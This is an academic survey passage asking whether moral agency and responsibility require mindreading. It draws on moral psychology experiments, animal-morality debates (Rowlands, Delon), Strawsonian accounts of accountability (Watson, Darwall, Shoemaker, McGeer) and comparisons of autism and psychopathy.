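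Young and Waytz argue that people use mindreading even when they blame someone for an accident. In one story, Grace gives her co-worker a powder that she falsely believes is sugar. Participants judge her belief to be less reasonable if the co-worker dies than if nothing happens, so they blame her more for being careless. But Grace has the same evidence in both versions. The death seems to change what people think of her mind, so their judgment does not depend on mindreading alone.

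### Evidence from the brain

The right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, is especially active when people think about what others believe. In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) found that this region was active during all four kinds of story, and most active during those in which someone tried and failed to cause harm.

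Tsoi and Young report that the region also responds when a story doesn't mention beliefs, which suggests that the response doesn't come only from reading about them. The region is more active when people read that the powder is toxic than when they read that it fills the container, perhaps because they wonder whether Grace knew it was toxic. People with a stronger response in the region also tend to blame her less for the accident.

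Brain scans can't show whether activity in the region affects what people decide. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation* by interfering with the region using magnetic pulses. Participants then judged failed attempts to harm as more permissible than they did after pulses to a control region. They gave less weight to what the person believed and more to the fact that nobody got hurt.

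Ye and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, used a weak electric current instead. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, people blamed failed attempts less when the current was set to dampen the right junction and excite the left, and blamed successful harms more when the arrangement was reversed. But Leloup and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note inconsistent results, with stimulation sometimes changing judgements of failed attempts and sometimes of accidents.

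The stimulation experiments support the view that people ordinarily use mindreading to judge others, but they don't show that people can't judge without it. After the pulses, participants still judged others but relied more on outcomes.

Patients with damage to another region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, judge failed attempts to harm more leniently than accidental harm. Young and Waytz think these patients can tell that Grace meant to poison her co-worker but don't feel the usual emotion in response. If so, someone can understand an intention and still not condemn it.

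### Verdicts that pay less attention to the mind

Young children also judge largely by outcomes. In one story, a child leaves a cupcake in a paper bag, and a friend throws the bag out, thinking it is rubbish. Three- and four-year-olds tend to blame the friend because the cupcake is gone. Five-year-olds can usually pass a false-belief test, but many still think someone who poisons another person by mistake is as bad as someone who does it on purpose. According to Young and Waytz, children fully excuse accidents from about age seven. Autistic adults who pass standard false-belief tests also judge accidents more harshly than other adults do.

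Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found that children use intentions to decide whether someone was naughty before they use them to decide whether the person deserves punishment. Understanding a mistake is evidently different from treating it as an excuse. If a three-year-old who calls the friend naughty is judging conduct, then judging conduct doesn't require the concept of false belief. It might still require something simpler, such as recognising that the friend was trying to throw the bag away.

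Adults care less about intentions when they judge acts they find impure. Young and Saxe (2011) compared harms, such as serving peanuts to a cousin with an allergy, with purity violations, such as incest. People thought it much worse to serve the peanuts knowingly than unknowingly, but knowledge made a smaller difference to how they judged someone who slept with a long-lost sibling. They also thought worse of someone who nearly slept with a real sibling, but was interrupted by a fire alarm, than of someone who slept with a person wrongly believed to be a sibling. Tsoi and Young suggest that purity rules exist to protect people from contamination, which is just as dangerous when nobody intends it.

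The weight people give to intentions also varies between societies. In 2016, the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and his colleagues compared eight small-scale societies with two Western communities. In all ten, people took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but these factors mattered far less in some than in others.

Courts sometimes disregard a defendant's state of mind altogether. Under strict liability, a butcher who sells contaminated meat may be guilty of an offence even if he took every precaution and had no way of knowing. Such rules are weaker evidence about moral judgement, because a lawmaker can support them to protect the public without thinking the butcher did anything morally wrong.

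### When the verdict comes first

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that moral views can also affect what people say about someone's intentions. In his best-known example, the head of a company approves a plan to make money, knowing that it will harm the environment but not caring. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the plan will help the environment and he cares just as little, most people say that he did not help it intentionally.

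People's opinion of someone's character can have a similar effect. In a study that Tsoi and Young describe, participants played an investment game in which some of the other players shared money fairly and some didn't. They then read about harmful things these players had supposedly done, such as shrinking a roommate's sweater. The stories included no information about intentions, but participants judged the same act more intentional if an unfair player had done it.

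According to *Pervasive Impact*, researchers disagree about whether Knobe's effect is a quirk in how people attribute intentional action or a sign that moral judgement shapes everyday psychology more generally. Cova doubts that the influence is deep. He and two colleagues have argued that moral views change how people describe others' mental states but not what they think those states are.

Knobe's effect doesn't show that people can judge the head of the company without mindreading. If people need moral views before they can attribute intentions, judging cannot always depend on attributing intentions first. But the view they need in Knobe's example may only be that pollution is bad, which is a view about an outcome, not anyone's conduct. They also have to understand that he knew about the pollution, since few people would say he caused it intentionally if he hadn't known.

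### What counts as judging

Nearly all these experiments tested people capable of mindreading, so they can't show what a creature without it could do. Suppose such a creature lived on the ward and growled at anyone who took water from a patient. It would growl whether a nurse took the water out of kindness, out of spite or because she had confused two beds.

A defender of the judgement version will say that the creature is only enforcing a rule. Judging conduct requires judging what someone *did*, and the two nurses did different things. The kind nurse protected the patient and the spiteful one tormented him, although their hands moved in the same way.

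This is a good argument about some judgements. Anyone who excuses the nurse for confusing two beds, on the grounds that it was a mistake, must attribute a mistaken belief to her. The argument is less convincing about the judgement that somebody broke a rule, which people sometimes make with little thought for intentions. A three-year-old who says "You're not allowed to take that" seems to be judging conduct, if rather crudely. The first half of the case for the judgement version therefore succeeds only if a moral agent must be able to recognise excuses and motives as well as broken rules.

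### Jack's window

European courts used to put animals on trial. Musschenga (2013), in *Animal Morality and Human Morality*, reports that the historian Edward Evans found over 191 cases of people prosecuting or excommunicating animals, from the ninth century to the twentieth. The courts apparently assumed the animals knew the rules. Musschenga thinks an individual deserves blame only if it is aware, or could be made aware, of the norm it broke.

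Cova disagrees. He thinks a being can be a moral agent without being a moral judge, meaning a being able to judge things right or wrong. He points out that many people have believed the story of Adam and Eve, in which God punishes them for eating the fruit even though they had no knowledge of good and evil until they ate it.

Cova accepts that ignorance can be an excuse, but thinks philosophers have confused two kinds of ignorance. If someone gives a child a peanut butter sandwich without knowing she is allergic to peanuts, we accept the excuse "I didn't know I was doing something wrong". We are much less willing to accept it from someone who gave the child the sandwich to kill her and says he didn't know poisoning was wrong.

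People can also deserve praise without judging that what they are doing is right. Cova imagines a man who sees a child drowning in a pond and dives in without stopping to consider whether he should. Another man dives in because he has worked out that it is right. The first man seems at least as praiseworthy, and Cova suspects there is something wrong with the second, who ought to be thinking about the child.

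Cova's example of blame is Jack, who has had a bad day, finds a car parked too close to his, and smashes its window in a rage without considering whether this is wrong. Cova finds it very counterintuitive to say that Jack is not responsible and doesn't have to pay for the repairs. Many participants in the experiment from which Cova took the case thought Jack deserved blame.

Monsó answers that Jack is a healthy adult who could have judged that smashing the window was wrong, but failed to. That failure may be an important part of why we blame him. If a severe disability had made Jack unable to understand that it was wrong, making him pay would be counterintuitive.

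Cova had anticipated this kind of answer. He asks why it should matter whether someone has the ability to judge if it makes no difference whether they use it. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. John decides to kill his wife, not knowing that a chip in his brain would have made him do it if he had decided otherwise. John couldn't have avoided killing her, but the chip did nothing, so he seems just as responsible as he would be without it. Similarly, the man who dives into the pond without thinking doesn't use his ability to judge. If he had been born without it, he would have saved the child in the same way and for the same reason.

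The argument works better for praise than for blame. The man at the pond didn't need to judge anything, so nothing is missing from what he did. Jack did need to stop and think, and we blame him partly because he didn't. We couldn't blame someone for that if he had never been able to stop and think. So an ability a person doesn't use can affect how much blame he deserves, even though it played no part in causing the act.

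To meet this difficulty, Cova imagines another case, a man with brain damage from birth who has no concept of right or wrong but knows exactly what pain is and enjoys torturing people. Cova thinks this man deserves blame. He also imagines the opposite, a man who has no moral concepts but cares deeply about others and spends his life helping them. Cova says that if this second man saved your life, you would feel you owed him something, and that you don't owe people anything merely for being nice.

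Monsó could reply that both men are moral subjects, one with bad motives and the other with good ones, but that neither is a moral agent. Even Cova thinks it may be inappropriate to punish someone who can't understand why he is being punished. Monsó finds it hard to see how a man could be fully responsible for a crime if his limitations make him unfit for punishment.

### Good will without judgement

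Monsó's reply relies on Rowlands's distinction between having a moral motive and being responsible for it. Rowlands defends the distinction with a 1993 case in which two ten-year-old boys in England abducted, tortured and murdered a small child. He thinks the boys' motives were evil even though they were too young to be responsible.

Rowlands also rejects a common argument that a creature can have moral motives only if it can examine them. Some philosophers think a motive can be moral only if its owner can control it, and that we gain this control by examining our motives. Rowlands objects that this leads to a regress. If a creature has no control over its motives until it examines them, it isn't clear what gives it control over the examination.

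In *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, Delon (2024) argues that motive and responsibility are harder to separate than Rowlands thinks. Delon draws on a theory, going back to Strawson, that people are responsible for an act if it expresses the quality of their will (good will, ill will or indifference). Someone with good will cares about whatever in fact makes an act right, but doesn't have to think of it *as* right. The usual example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. Huck deserves praise because he cares about Jim.

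If Huck doesn't need to judge correctly, perhaps an animal doesn't need to judge at all. Rowlands tells of a dog on a busy highway in Chile that wove through the traffic and dragged an unconscious dog to safety. The quality-of-will theory seems to make the rescuer responsible:

1. The dog acted out of concern for its companion, and this is a moral motive.
2. A creature that acts out of concern for what makes an act right shows good will, whether or not it has the concept of right.
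3. A creature is responsible for acts that express its good or ill will.
4. So the dog is responsible for the rescue.

Rowlands accepts the first step and rejects the conclusion. Delon thinks this leaves Rowlands with a dilemma. He must either accept that some animals are responsible for what they do or admit that their motives are moral only in some weaker sense. Arpaly, who developed a leading version of the theory, would deny the first step. She thinks a dog may sometimes come close to acting for moral reasons, but can't keep track of things like respect for persons.

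Rowlands could also reject the theory itself. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deserve blame without being able to respond to moral considerations, and Talbert (2021) joins this debate in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*. But Delon points out that Rowlands offers no theory of responsibility to replace it. Delon is not persuaded by the case of the two boys either. An English court did convict them, and adults have a reason to judge children's motives that doesn't apply to animals, because doing so helps children become responsible adults.

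The dilemma affects Monsó's account too. If Higgins's sadness about Jane's crying is a moral motive, the theory may make him responsible for comforting her, although he can neither judge conduct nor read minds. Monsó could avoid this by saying that Higgins cares about Jane's crying but not about the distress that makes it right to comfort her. But that would concede much of what Monsó's critics say about Higgins's motive.

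### Ways out of the dilemma

Holding animals responsible for their good deeds could harm them. If an elephant deserves praise for helping the sick, an orca may deserve blame for tormenting a baby seal. Delon worries that people would treat wolves and coyotes even worse if they thought these animals were wicked.

One suggestion is that animals can deserve praise but not blame. Some philosophers think that a person deserves blame only if she could have acted differently, but can deserve praise simply for doing the right thing for the right reason. On this view, an animal with good motives and little self-control could deserve praise but not blame. Delon notes that Rowlands can't defend his view this way, because he denies that the moral evaluation of motives depends on control.

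Responsibility may also come in degrees, so that a dog barely capable of concern would deserve only a little credit or blame. Delon doubts that people could keep their reactions in proportion, since they already blame small children and people with addictions too much. And if the dog is barely responsible because its concern is slight, its motives may be shallower than Rowlands supposed.

Delon also considers giving up the claim that animals are moral. Chimpanzees and some other animals seem to follow the norms of their groups, and we could admire how well they do so without treating those norms as moral ones. This would avoid the dilemma but abandon the category of moral subject that Rowlands set out to defend.

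The most promising answer comes from the philosopher Gary Watson, who distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. An act is *attributable* to someone if it reflects well or badly on them, as a brave rescue reflects well on the rescuer. Someone is *accountable* for an act if others may demand that they answer for it. Watson thinks animals have neither kind of responsibility, because they can't adopt ends of their own. Delon, however, is inclined to say that we can call a dog brave or vicious but shouldn't hold it to account.

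If Delon is right, whether a moral agent must be able to judge depends on the kind of responsibility in question. The Chilean dog's courage can be its own even if the dog has never judged anything. But a creature that can't tell right from wrong can hardly answer an accusation of wrongdoing, because it can't understand the accusation.

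## Answering to others

Suppose the visitor gives the fasting patient his water after all, and the nurse is furious. The accountability version requires the visitor to be able to understand her anger as a complaint, whatever the visitor's motives or judgements were.

### Good will and ill will

The link between responsibility and feelings such as anger goes back to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Philosophers had long argued about whether anyone could deserve blame if determinism were true, meaning roughly that earlier causes settle everything people do. Strawson thought they had forgotten what it is like to deal with other people. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt. But you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. People demand some good will from one another, and resentment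 is a reaction to its absence. Sometimes a bad attitude is the whole injury, as with a deliberate insult.

If a spiteful nurse torments a patient, he will resent it, and a visitor who sees this may be indignant on his behalf. If the nurse realizes what she has done, she may feel guilty. Strawson thinks these three attitudes are connected in human beings. Someone who resented every injury to himself but was never indignant for anyone else would be highly abnormal, if such a person could exist at all.

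Some pleas, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", show that an injury didn't come from ill will. They excuse the person this time but leave others free to resent what he does next. Other pleas, such as "He's only a child", concern the person rather than the act. They give us reason to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and see him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. Strawson says we can still fight, fear or pity such a person, and even love him in some ways, but we can't resent him, be grateful to him or quarrel with him.

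Strawson's list of exempt people includes children and people with serious mental illness. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (Biopolitical Philosophy, 2025) sets out three critiques of the list's underlying assumption that neurotypical adults are the only responsible people, or at least the standard ones.

### Blame as a demand

Holton observes in *Free Will XI*, a set of lecture notes, that Strawson can easily explain why ignorance and accidents are excuses. If resentment responds to a lack of good will, there is nothing to resent when the person had good will. The exemptions are harder to explain. A three-year-old who kicks his father may be full of ill will, yet few people would resent the kick as they would one from an adult.

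Gary Watson suggested in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987) that resentment is partly a way of addressing someone. A father who resents a kick is demanding better treatment, and he can sensibly demand it only from someone who can understand the demand. A three-year-old can't yet fully understand it.

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, explains what kind of demand this is. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain, perhaps just by whimpering, so that he wants the pain to stop. This gives him a reason to move, but it is the same reason anyone else in a position to help would have. Or you could demand that he get off. If he accepts your authority to demand this, he has a different kind of reason, which depends on his relation to you, and he must also accept that you may complain if he doesn't move. Darwall calls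 this a second-personal reason. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint* gives the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. A private who refuses a valid order has in some sense wronged the sergeant, as well as making a mistake.

The philosopher David Shoemaker asks for more than this in his 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins*, whose theory Talbert's 2016 review describes in detail. Shoemaker thinks that when we hold someone accountable, we typically respond with anger or gratitude to how they regard us. When we are angry at someone for slighting us, we want them to take up our point of view and appreciate what the slight has done to us. Only someone capable of empathy can do this. In Shoemaker's sense, empathy means either coming to see what matters to another person as a possible reason for oneself, or coming to feel what they feel.

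Put together, these ideas yield an argument for the accountability version:

1. To hold someone responsible for a wrong is to blame them for it.
2. To blame someone is to address a demand to them.
3. It makes sense to address a demand only to someone who can grasp it.
4. To grasp the demand, a person must understand what the one who blames feels and expects, and why.
5. Nobody can understand this without attributing mental states.
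6. So others can rightly hold a being responsible only if it can attribute mental states.

### Blaming people who can't hear

A woman may blame her late grandfather for gambling away the family's house, although he can no longer hear any demand she makes. People also blame one another without saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that private blame is more familiar than private praise. These cases count against the premise that blaming someone always involves addressing them.

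Talbert adds wrongdoers who can understand others' complaints but won't heed them, such as a devoted Mafioso or torturer. Shoemaker could say that a Mafioso still has a dormant capacity for empathy, which anger might awaken. But Talbert points out that those who blame the Mafioso often don't expect to get through to him, so their anger can hardly depend on that aim. He suggests that one kind of anger is simply a response to being treated with unjustifiable cruelty by another intelligent being.

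In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) replies that blame evolved because it gets others to behave better, and that several other functions grew out of this main one. Blame can also signal to bystanders that the wrongdoer was capable of better, or that the person who blames will stand up for the rule. Blaming the dead serves only these secondary functions.

This is a good answer about the grandfather, who could have understood his granddaughter's complaint when he was alive. Nobody blames a dead dog in the same way for having bitten someone. We can keep the premise if we weaken it, so that blaming someone means making a complaint they could have understood at some time.

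The weaker premise doesn't help with someone who never could have understood. Watson saw that his own proposal might let extreme evil count as an excuse. A cruel man to whom other people's complaints mean nothing would be exempt, while a slightly less cruel man would be to blame. We can avoid this result by separating people who can't understand a complaint from people who won't try. McGeer draws much the same distinction, and would exempt a hardened wrongdoer only on good evidence of a psychological disorder. The argument would still excuse a small number of people whom most of us would be inclined to blame.

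It also matters when someone must be able to understand. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that builds on Watson's work, argues that those who call someone to answer must consider what he is capable of now, as well as what he was capable of when he acted. Suppose a man commits a robbery and ten years later has severe dementia. His victims can still blame him for the robbery, but demanding an explanation from him would be senseless, because those who demand an answer must be ready to listen to it.

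### Finding fault and demanding an answer

The robber's case suggests that finding fault with someone differs from calling them to account, as Watson held when he distinguished attributability from accountability. Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility:

- Attributability concerns a person's character, and we respond to it with admiration or disdain.
- Answerability concerns a person's judgement, and we respond with approval or disapproval. The person must be able to say why they did one thing instead of another.
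- Accountability concerns a person's regard for others, and we respond with anger or gratitude.

Someone can be responsible in one of these ways and not in another. Shoemaker thinks it may be unfair to criticise an adult with a mild intellectual disability for poor judgement, but fair to demand that she "feel what she has done", because she may be able to do that without complicated reasoning. He suggests that the reverse may be true of some autistic people. He develops the point about feeling in *Empathic Control?*, arguing that people hold one another responsible for a kind of regard that neither choice nor judgement governs.

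Companies are a case that doesn't involve disability. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, argues that a corporation can do blameworthy things but lacks the capacities that would make it a fit target of angry blame. For example, a hospital company might cut so many staff that patients go thirsty. The company is at fault and a court can fine it, but it can't feel what it has done to the patients, although its managers can. Shoemaker thinks this looks like a paradox only if we assume there is a single kind of responsibility.

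*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012) defends a unified account of responsibility against Shoemaker, who divides it into kinds. Smith argues that we are responsible for whatever reflects our judgements about reasons, and that others can in principle ask us to justify those judgements. If she is right, we can't attribute a fault that reflects such judgements to someone without treating them as able to answer for it. *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility* (Talbert 2018) also challenges Shoemaker's distinctions. Talbert argues that Shoemaker hasn't given good enough reasons for requiring different abilities for each kind of responsibility, and that without those requirements the kinds may not be distinct.

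But Smith's view alone doesn't support the accountability version. A manager could reply to a stranger's letter by justifying a decision to cut staff, without knowing or caring what the stranger felt when writing it. To justify themselves, people must understand the question and their own reasons. The argument needs the further claim that someone who blames another person is asking for more than a justification.

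### Knowing the rule and the penalty

Someone might learn to behave well without understanding anyone's complaints. Suppose the visitor knows that nobody may give a fasting patient a drink, and that the nurse will send anyone who does so off the ward. The visitor can obey this rule to avoid the penalty, as a mouse can learn to avoid an electric shock.

Darwall argues that obeying out of fear is not the same as accepting a demand. A boxer respects his opponent's left jab, but he doesn't think it has any authority over him. People who obey the law only out of fear treat it the same way. The law, however, purports to give them a duty to obey even if nobody would punish them for disobeying.

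Respect for a rule, like fear, can take the place of respect for others' demands. Darwall imagines a man who scrupulously follows a rule against stepping on people's feet. The man thinks the rule is more important than any other consideration, but denies that anyone, even God, has the authority to demand that he follow it. In Darwall's view, this man respects the rule but not the people whose feet he avoids, and he can't consistently think he is morally obligated to avoid stepping on their feet.

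The man may still be responsible. If he slips and treads on someone, she can blame him, and he will understand her complaint even though he thinks she has no right to make it. The accountability version requires that an agent be able to understand a demand, whether or not he accepts it. A visitor who could see the nurse's anger only as a sign of the coming penalty would lack this ability.

Darwall's account supports the premise that grasping a demand takes mindreading, though perhaps not very much. To understand "Get off my foot" as a demand, the man standing on it must see that the speaker wants him to move and thinks she is entitled to insist on it. He doesn't need to know how much his boot hurts her. He could accept her authority over her own foot even if he had no idea what pain was like.

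Shoemaker would say that this man still hasn't grasped what she is angry about. This objection is strongest when the attitude itself is what hurts. "Don't insult people" is a simple rule, but the same words can be an insult from a stranger and a joke from a friend. To follow the rule in new situations, or to understand a complaint about breaking it, a person needs some idea of how the listener will take the words.

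### An apology that misses the point

The visitor gives the patient his water and tells him that the nurse is cruel for taking it away. The surgeon has to postpone the operation. When the nurse complains, the visitor says, "I'm sorry. I broke the rule about giving drinks to patients who are fasting."

The apology is sincere, and the visitor did break that rule. But the nurse is hurt mainly because the visitor assumed she would torment a sick man, and told him so without first asking her why she had taken the glass. According to Strawson, asking for forgiveness partly means admitting that others could properly resent the attitude we showed, and giving that attitude up. The visitor has admitted to breaking a rule but has said nothing about the attitude, so if the nurse says "That's all right", she will be forgiving only the broken rule, which she didn't much mind.

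The visitor is still responsible for what happened. People often misunderstand why someone is upset with them, and nobody thinks this exempts them from blame. The nurse can explain that she minds being taken for a bully. Most visitors would then see what they had done and apologize better the second time.

But suppose this visitor only replies, "I see. There is also a rule against calling nurses cruel." The visitor will keep the new rule, but may then hurt a porter or another patient in a way that no rule covers yet. Darwall could still count this visitor as accountable, since the visitor accepts the nurse's authority to complain and will do as she asks. On Shoemaker's theory, the visitor is not fully accountable if no explanation would help, because the nurse wanted the visitor to appreciate how it felt to be called cruel, and the visitor can't.

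Each of them seems right about part of the case. The nurse can fairly insist that the visitor stop accusing people, and complain if it happens again. But it would be pointless for her to keep demanding an understanding the visitor will never have. So the premise that a person must understand what the other feels, and why, is true of a full apology, but a person can meet some other demands of accountability with less understanding.

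### Learning from an audience

McGeer thinks people acquire and keep the ability to grasp a demand largely because others hold them responsible. In her view, it is a mistake to assume, as the argument has so far, that a person either has or lacks this ability when the demand is made.

She contrasts her view with two others. Some of Strawson's followers think being responsible is like being fashionable. White knee-socks are fashionable if the people who set the fashion approve of them, and no other fact about the socks could make that approval right or wrong. Other followers think being responsible is like being red. We pick out red things by how they look to us, but whatever makes them red is there even when no one is looking. Similarly, our resentment may pick out a real ability to understand what others expect and live up to it.

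McGeer mentions a sixteenth-century French court that tried the rats of Autun for stealing grain. Their lawyer won the case, but he never questioned whether a court could sensibly accuse rats of anything. If responsibility were like fashion, the rats would have been responsible for as long as everyone agreed to treat them as responsible. This is a good reason to prefer the comparison with colour.

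That comparison raises its own problem. If a wrongdoer had the ability to do better and it merely failed her this time, like a good switch that sticks once, McGeer thinks the wrongdoer seems to deserve consolation more than blame. McGeer's solution is to treat the ability as a skill. People learn a language by using it with others, and lose it if they stop. Similarly, they learn to notice moral reasons, and keep noticing them, because others react to what they do.

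Blame and the reply to it form an exchange. If the nurse blames the visitor and the visitor feels guilty, this shows that the visitor has, in McGeer's words, "understood what motivated" the complaint and will try to do better. The nurse can then forgive the visitor, which gives the visitor confidence. Or the visitor may be indignant and say that nobody had put up a sign. They then have to work out which of them missed something, and perhaps both did. McGeer takes "You could have done otherwise" to be encouragement as well as a statement of fact.

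In joint work on this idea, McGeer and the philosopher Philip Pettit hold that people are sensitive to reasons directly, but also to an audience, real or imagined. A tired nurse who has grown short with her patients might wonder what a patient's daughter would think if she were listening. The thought reminds her that the patients are frightened, which she already knew, and after a while she may no longer need to imagine the daughter to remember it.

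Strawson warned against defending blame by its good effects. He said usefulness is not even the right sort of basis for practices such as blame as we understand them, since a person could be usefully blamed without deserving it. McGeer answers that people with this skill deserve the reactions they need to keep it, and that withholding those reactions would be disrespectful. This answer suits wrongdoers better than victims. A patient whom a nurse has tormented may not care whether his anger makes her a better nurse, because he wants her to admit what she did to him.

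On McGeer's account, a responsible agent needs only to be susceptible to others' reactions, provided that it experiences them as a form of moral address. The visitor therefore needn't have been able to see the nurse's point of view at the time, as long as her complaint can bring the visitor to see it. A child who only half understands why his sister is angry can begin to be responsible, because her anger helps him understand the rest. However, the account still requires mindreading. A dog that stops stealing food because its owner shouts is susceptible to anger, but it doesn't qualify as responsible unless it takes the shouting as a comment on what it did.

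### People who miss the audience's reactions

Many autistic people find it hard to tell how others are reacting to them, yet studies have found them no more likely than other people to behave immorally or commit crimes. If people needed others' reactions to stay responsive to moral reasons, we would expect those who miss many of these reactions to behave worse.

Critics otherwise sympathetic to McGeer's account have proposed a revision. They point out that an audience informs people which acts hurt others or break a norm, and also motivates them, because people want to be able to justify themselves. People who miss others' reactions usually lack only the information, and others can supply it in words. A visitor who doesn't notice that a remark has upset the patient's wife will understand if she says, "That hurt me, because it sounded as though you blamed him for being ill." If nobody had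 told the visitor, that may excuse the remark, but it doesn't exempt the visitor from responsibility in general.

The critics also give rules a larger role. Someone who has learned a rule from others can keep applying it without checking how they react. This can be an advantage, because other people's reactions are sometimes wrong. People who cheat on their taxes may feel justified if all their friends cheat too, but someone who cares less about their friends' approval may find it easier to remember that cheating is unfair.

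The philosopher Jules Holroyd has suggested imagining a better audience as another remedy for bad ones. The critics reply that anyone who can work out what an ideal audience would say already knows what is right, so doesn't need the audience. They think it is usually better to find and listen to the people one's acts affect, since imagination often fails when others' lives are very different from one's own. Slaveholders had an approving audience in other slaveholders and dismissed the complaints of the people they enslaved.

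The revision changes what the accountability version can reasonably require. A person can find out why someone is angry by quickly reading their face or by asking them. Someone who always has to ask can still grasp the complaint if they can understand the answer.

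## Autism and psychopathy as test cases

Philosophers who want to know what moral agency requires often compare autistic people with psychopaths. On the traditional picture, autistic people have difficulty working out what others think and feel, but many care a great deal about treating others well. Psychopaths understand other people well enough to deceive them but don't care what happens to them. If this picture is right, mindreading is not sufficient for moral agency, and perhaps not necessary either.

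A psychopath who read minds perfectly would not refute any of the four versions of the claim, since none implies that mindreading is enough for moral agency. A moral agent who could not read minds at all would be a serious counterexample, but the autistic people whom philosophers discuss can read minds to some extent, and often well.

Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social interaction and communication, along with repetitive or narrowly focused activities. It varies widely from person to person. In *Autism and Moral Responsibility*, Richman (2017) repeats a common saying, "When you've met one person with autism, you've met one person with autism." The philosophical debate is mostly about autistic people without intellectual disabilities, so its conclusions may not apply to other autistic people.

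Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare. Some symptoms are emotional, such as a lack of remorse and empathy, and others are behavioural, such as impulsiveness and committing crimes from a young age.

### Respect for reasons

The best-known use of the comparison is by Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*. She opposes the view, usually traced to David Hume, that morality depends on empathy. By empathy she means imagining oneself in another person's position and coming to feel as they do. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

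1. Psychopaths have no moral concern, and their lack of empathy seems to explain why.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy.
3. Yet many autistic people have moral concern.
4. So a lack of empathy can't be what explains the psychopaths' indifference.
5. Autistic people have a concern to act for good reasons, or "reverence for reason", and psychopaths don't.
6. So this concern, not empathy, is the core of moral agency.

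Kennett, quoted in Driver's *Caring and Empathy* (2010), writes that autistic people can recognise that "other people's interests are reason-giving in the same way as one's own". They may just find it hard to tell what those interests are.

One of Kennett's examples comes from Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer who once met someone sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell the person was upset and that something would help, but didn't know what, and the person was crying too hard to answer questions. Sinclair eventually realised the person needed to be touched. Kennett thinks Sinclair acted from an explicit concern to do the right thing, where other people might have relied on empathy.

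Bollard (2013) argues in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* that other motives would fit the story just as well. Sinclair may have wanted to do whatever people normally do, or may have been moved by the tears and wanted to comfort the person. Michael Slote, a philosopher who makes empathy central to morality, similarly suspects that the autistic people in Kennett's examples mainly want to fit in or please others. The same motives could explain why almost anyone comforts a stranger, so this is no reason to doubt autistic people's motives in particular. But these alternatives weaken Kennett's argument, which works only if the motive was respect for reasons and not sympathy.

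The example doesn't separate moral concern from mindreading either, because Sinclair knew that the person was upset. Treating other people's interests as reasons requires knowing that they have interests, which Cova thinks already takes some theory of mind. Even if Kennett is right that empathy is not the source of moral concern, the motive version could still be true.

### Feeling for others

Bollard mainly objects to the second step of the argument. She thinks autistic people have difficulty with cognitive empathy but that their affective empathy is largely intact. When the neurologist Oliver Sacks visited the autistic scientist Temple Grandin after a long trip, she didn't notice that he was tired and thirsty, and offered him nothing to drink. But when he told her about a young man with Tourette's syndrome who had gouged out his own eyes, the story affected her deeply.

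Bollard also cites two experiments. In one, by the psychologist Marian Sigman and her colleagues, parents who were playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice. When the distress was obvious enough to notice, they responded emotionally as often as the others did and went on to comfort the parent. In the other experiment, autistic participants had more trouble than the others working out what people in photographs were feeling, but once the researchers told them, they reacted just as emotionally.

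Psychopaths have roughly the opposite profile. Their bodies react unusually weakly to distress in other people's faces and voices. Bollard mentions Pete, a 17-year-old psychopath who refused to fetch some things from the shops when his mother, who was ill and visibly in pain, asked him to. Bollard accepts that moral agency requires reverence for reason, but doubts that this is enough without affective empathy.

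She finds support for this in Immanuel Kant, whom philosophers often see as hostile to emotion. Kant thought we have an indirect duty to cultivate compassionate feelings, and so should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons. Bollard suggests that affective empathy helps people notice when someone needs help. This is plausible in general, but it fits her evidence about autistic people poorly. The children in Sigman's experiment responded with feeling only after they had noticed that a parent was hurt, so the feeling can't be what made them notice. It may explain why they went on to help.

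The philosopher Elisa Aaltola gives affective empathy an even larger role. *Empatian lajeista ja niiden moraalisesta*, a Finnish review of her book *Varieties of Empathy*, describes her model of moral agency as a set of rings. Affective empathy is at the centre, reason and the other kinds of empathy form the next ring, and reflective empathy, which brings the rest together, forms the outermost. On this model, someone who finds it hard to read minds but is moved by others' suffering still has the core of moral agency, which a psychopath lacks.

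Comparing autism with psychopathy can't settle whether feeling or reason is the core of moral agency, because psychopaths seem to have problems with both. They tend to be impulsive and to ignore the consequences of their actions, even for themselves. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that their practical reasoning is impaired, so theories that base morality on reason can explain their immorality as well as theories that base it on emotion can. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concludes that the evidence about psychopaths is compatible with basing morality on reason.

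### More than one source of moral concern

*Varieties of moral agency* (McGeer, 2008) uses autism and psychopathy to suggest that moral agency may have no single core. According to Driver, McGeer thinks that autistic people may lack empathy but have other feelings that support moral agency, such as a strong desire for order, which makes them care about rules. McGeer speculates that people have three kinds of concern: compassion for others, concern about their place in the social order, and concern about their place in the universe. If one of these is weak, a person may rely more on another.

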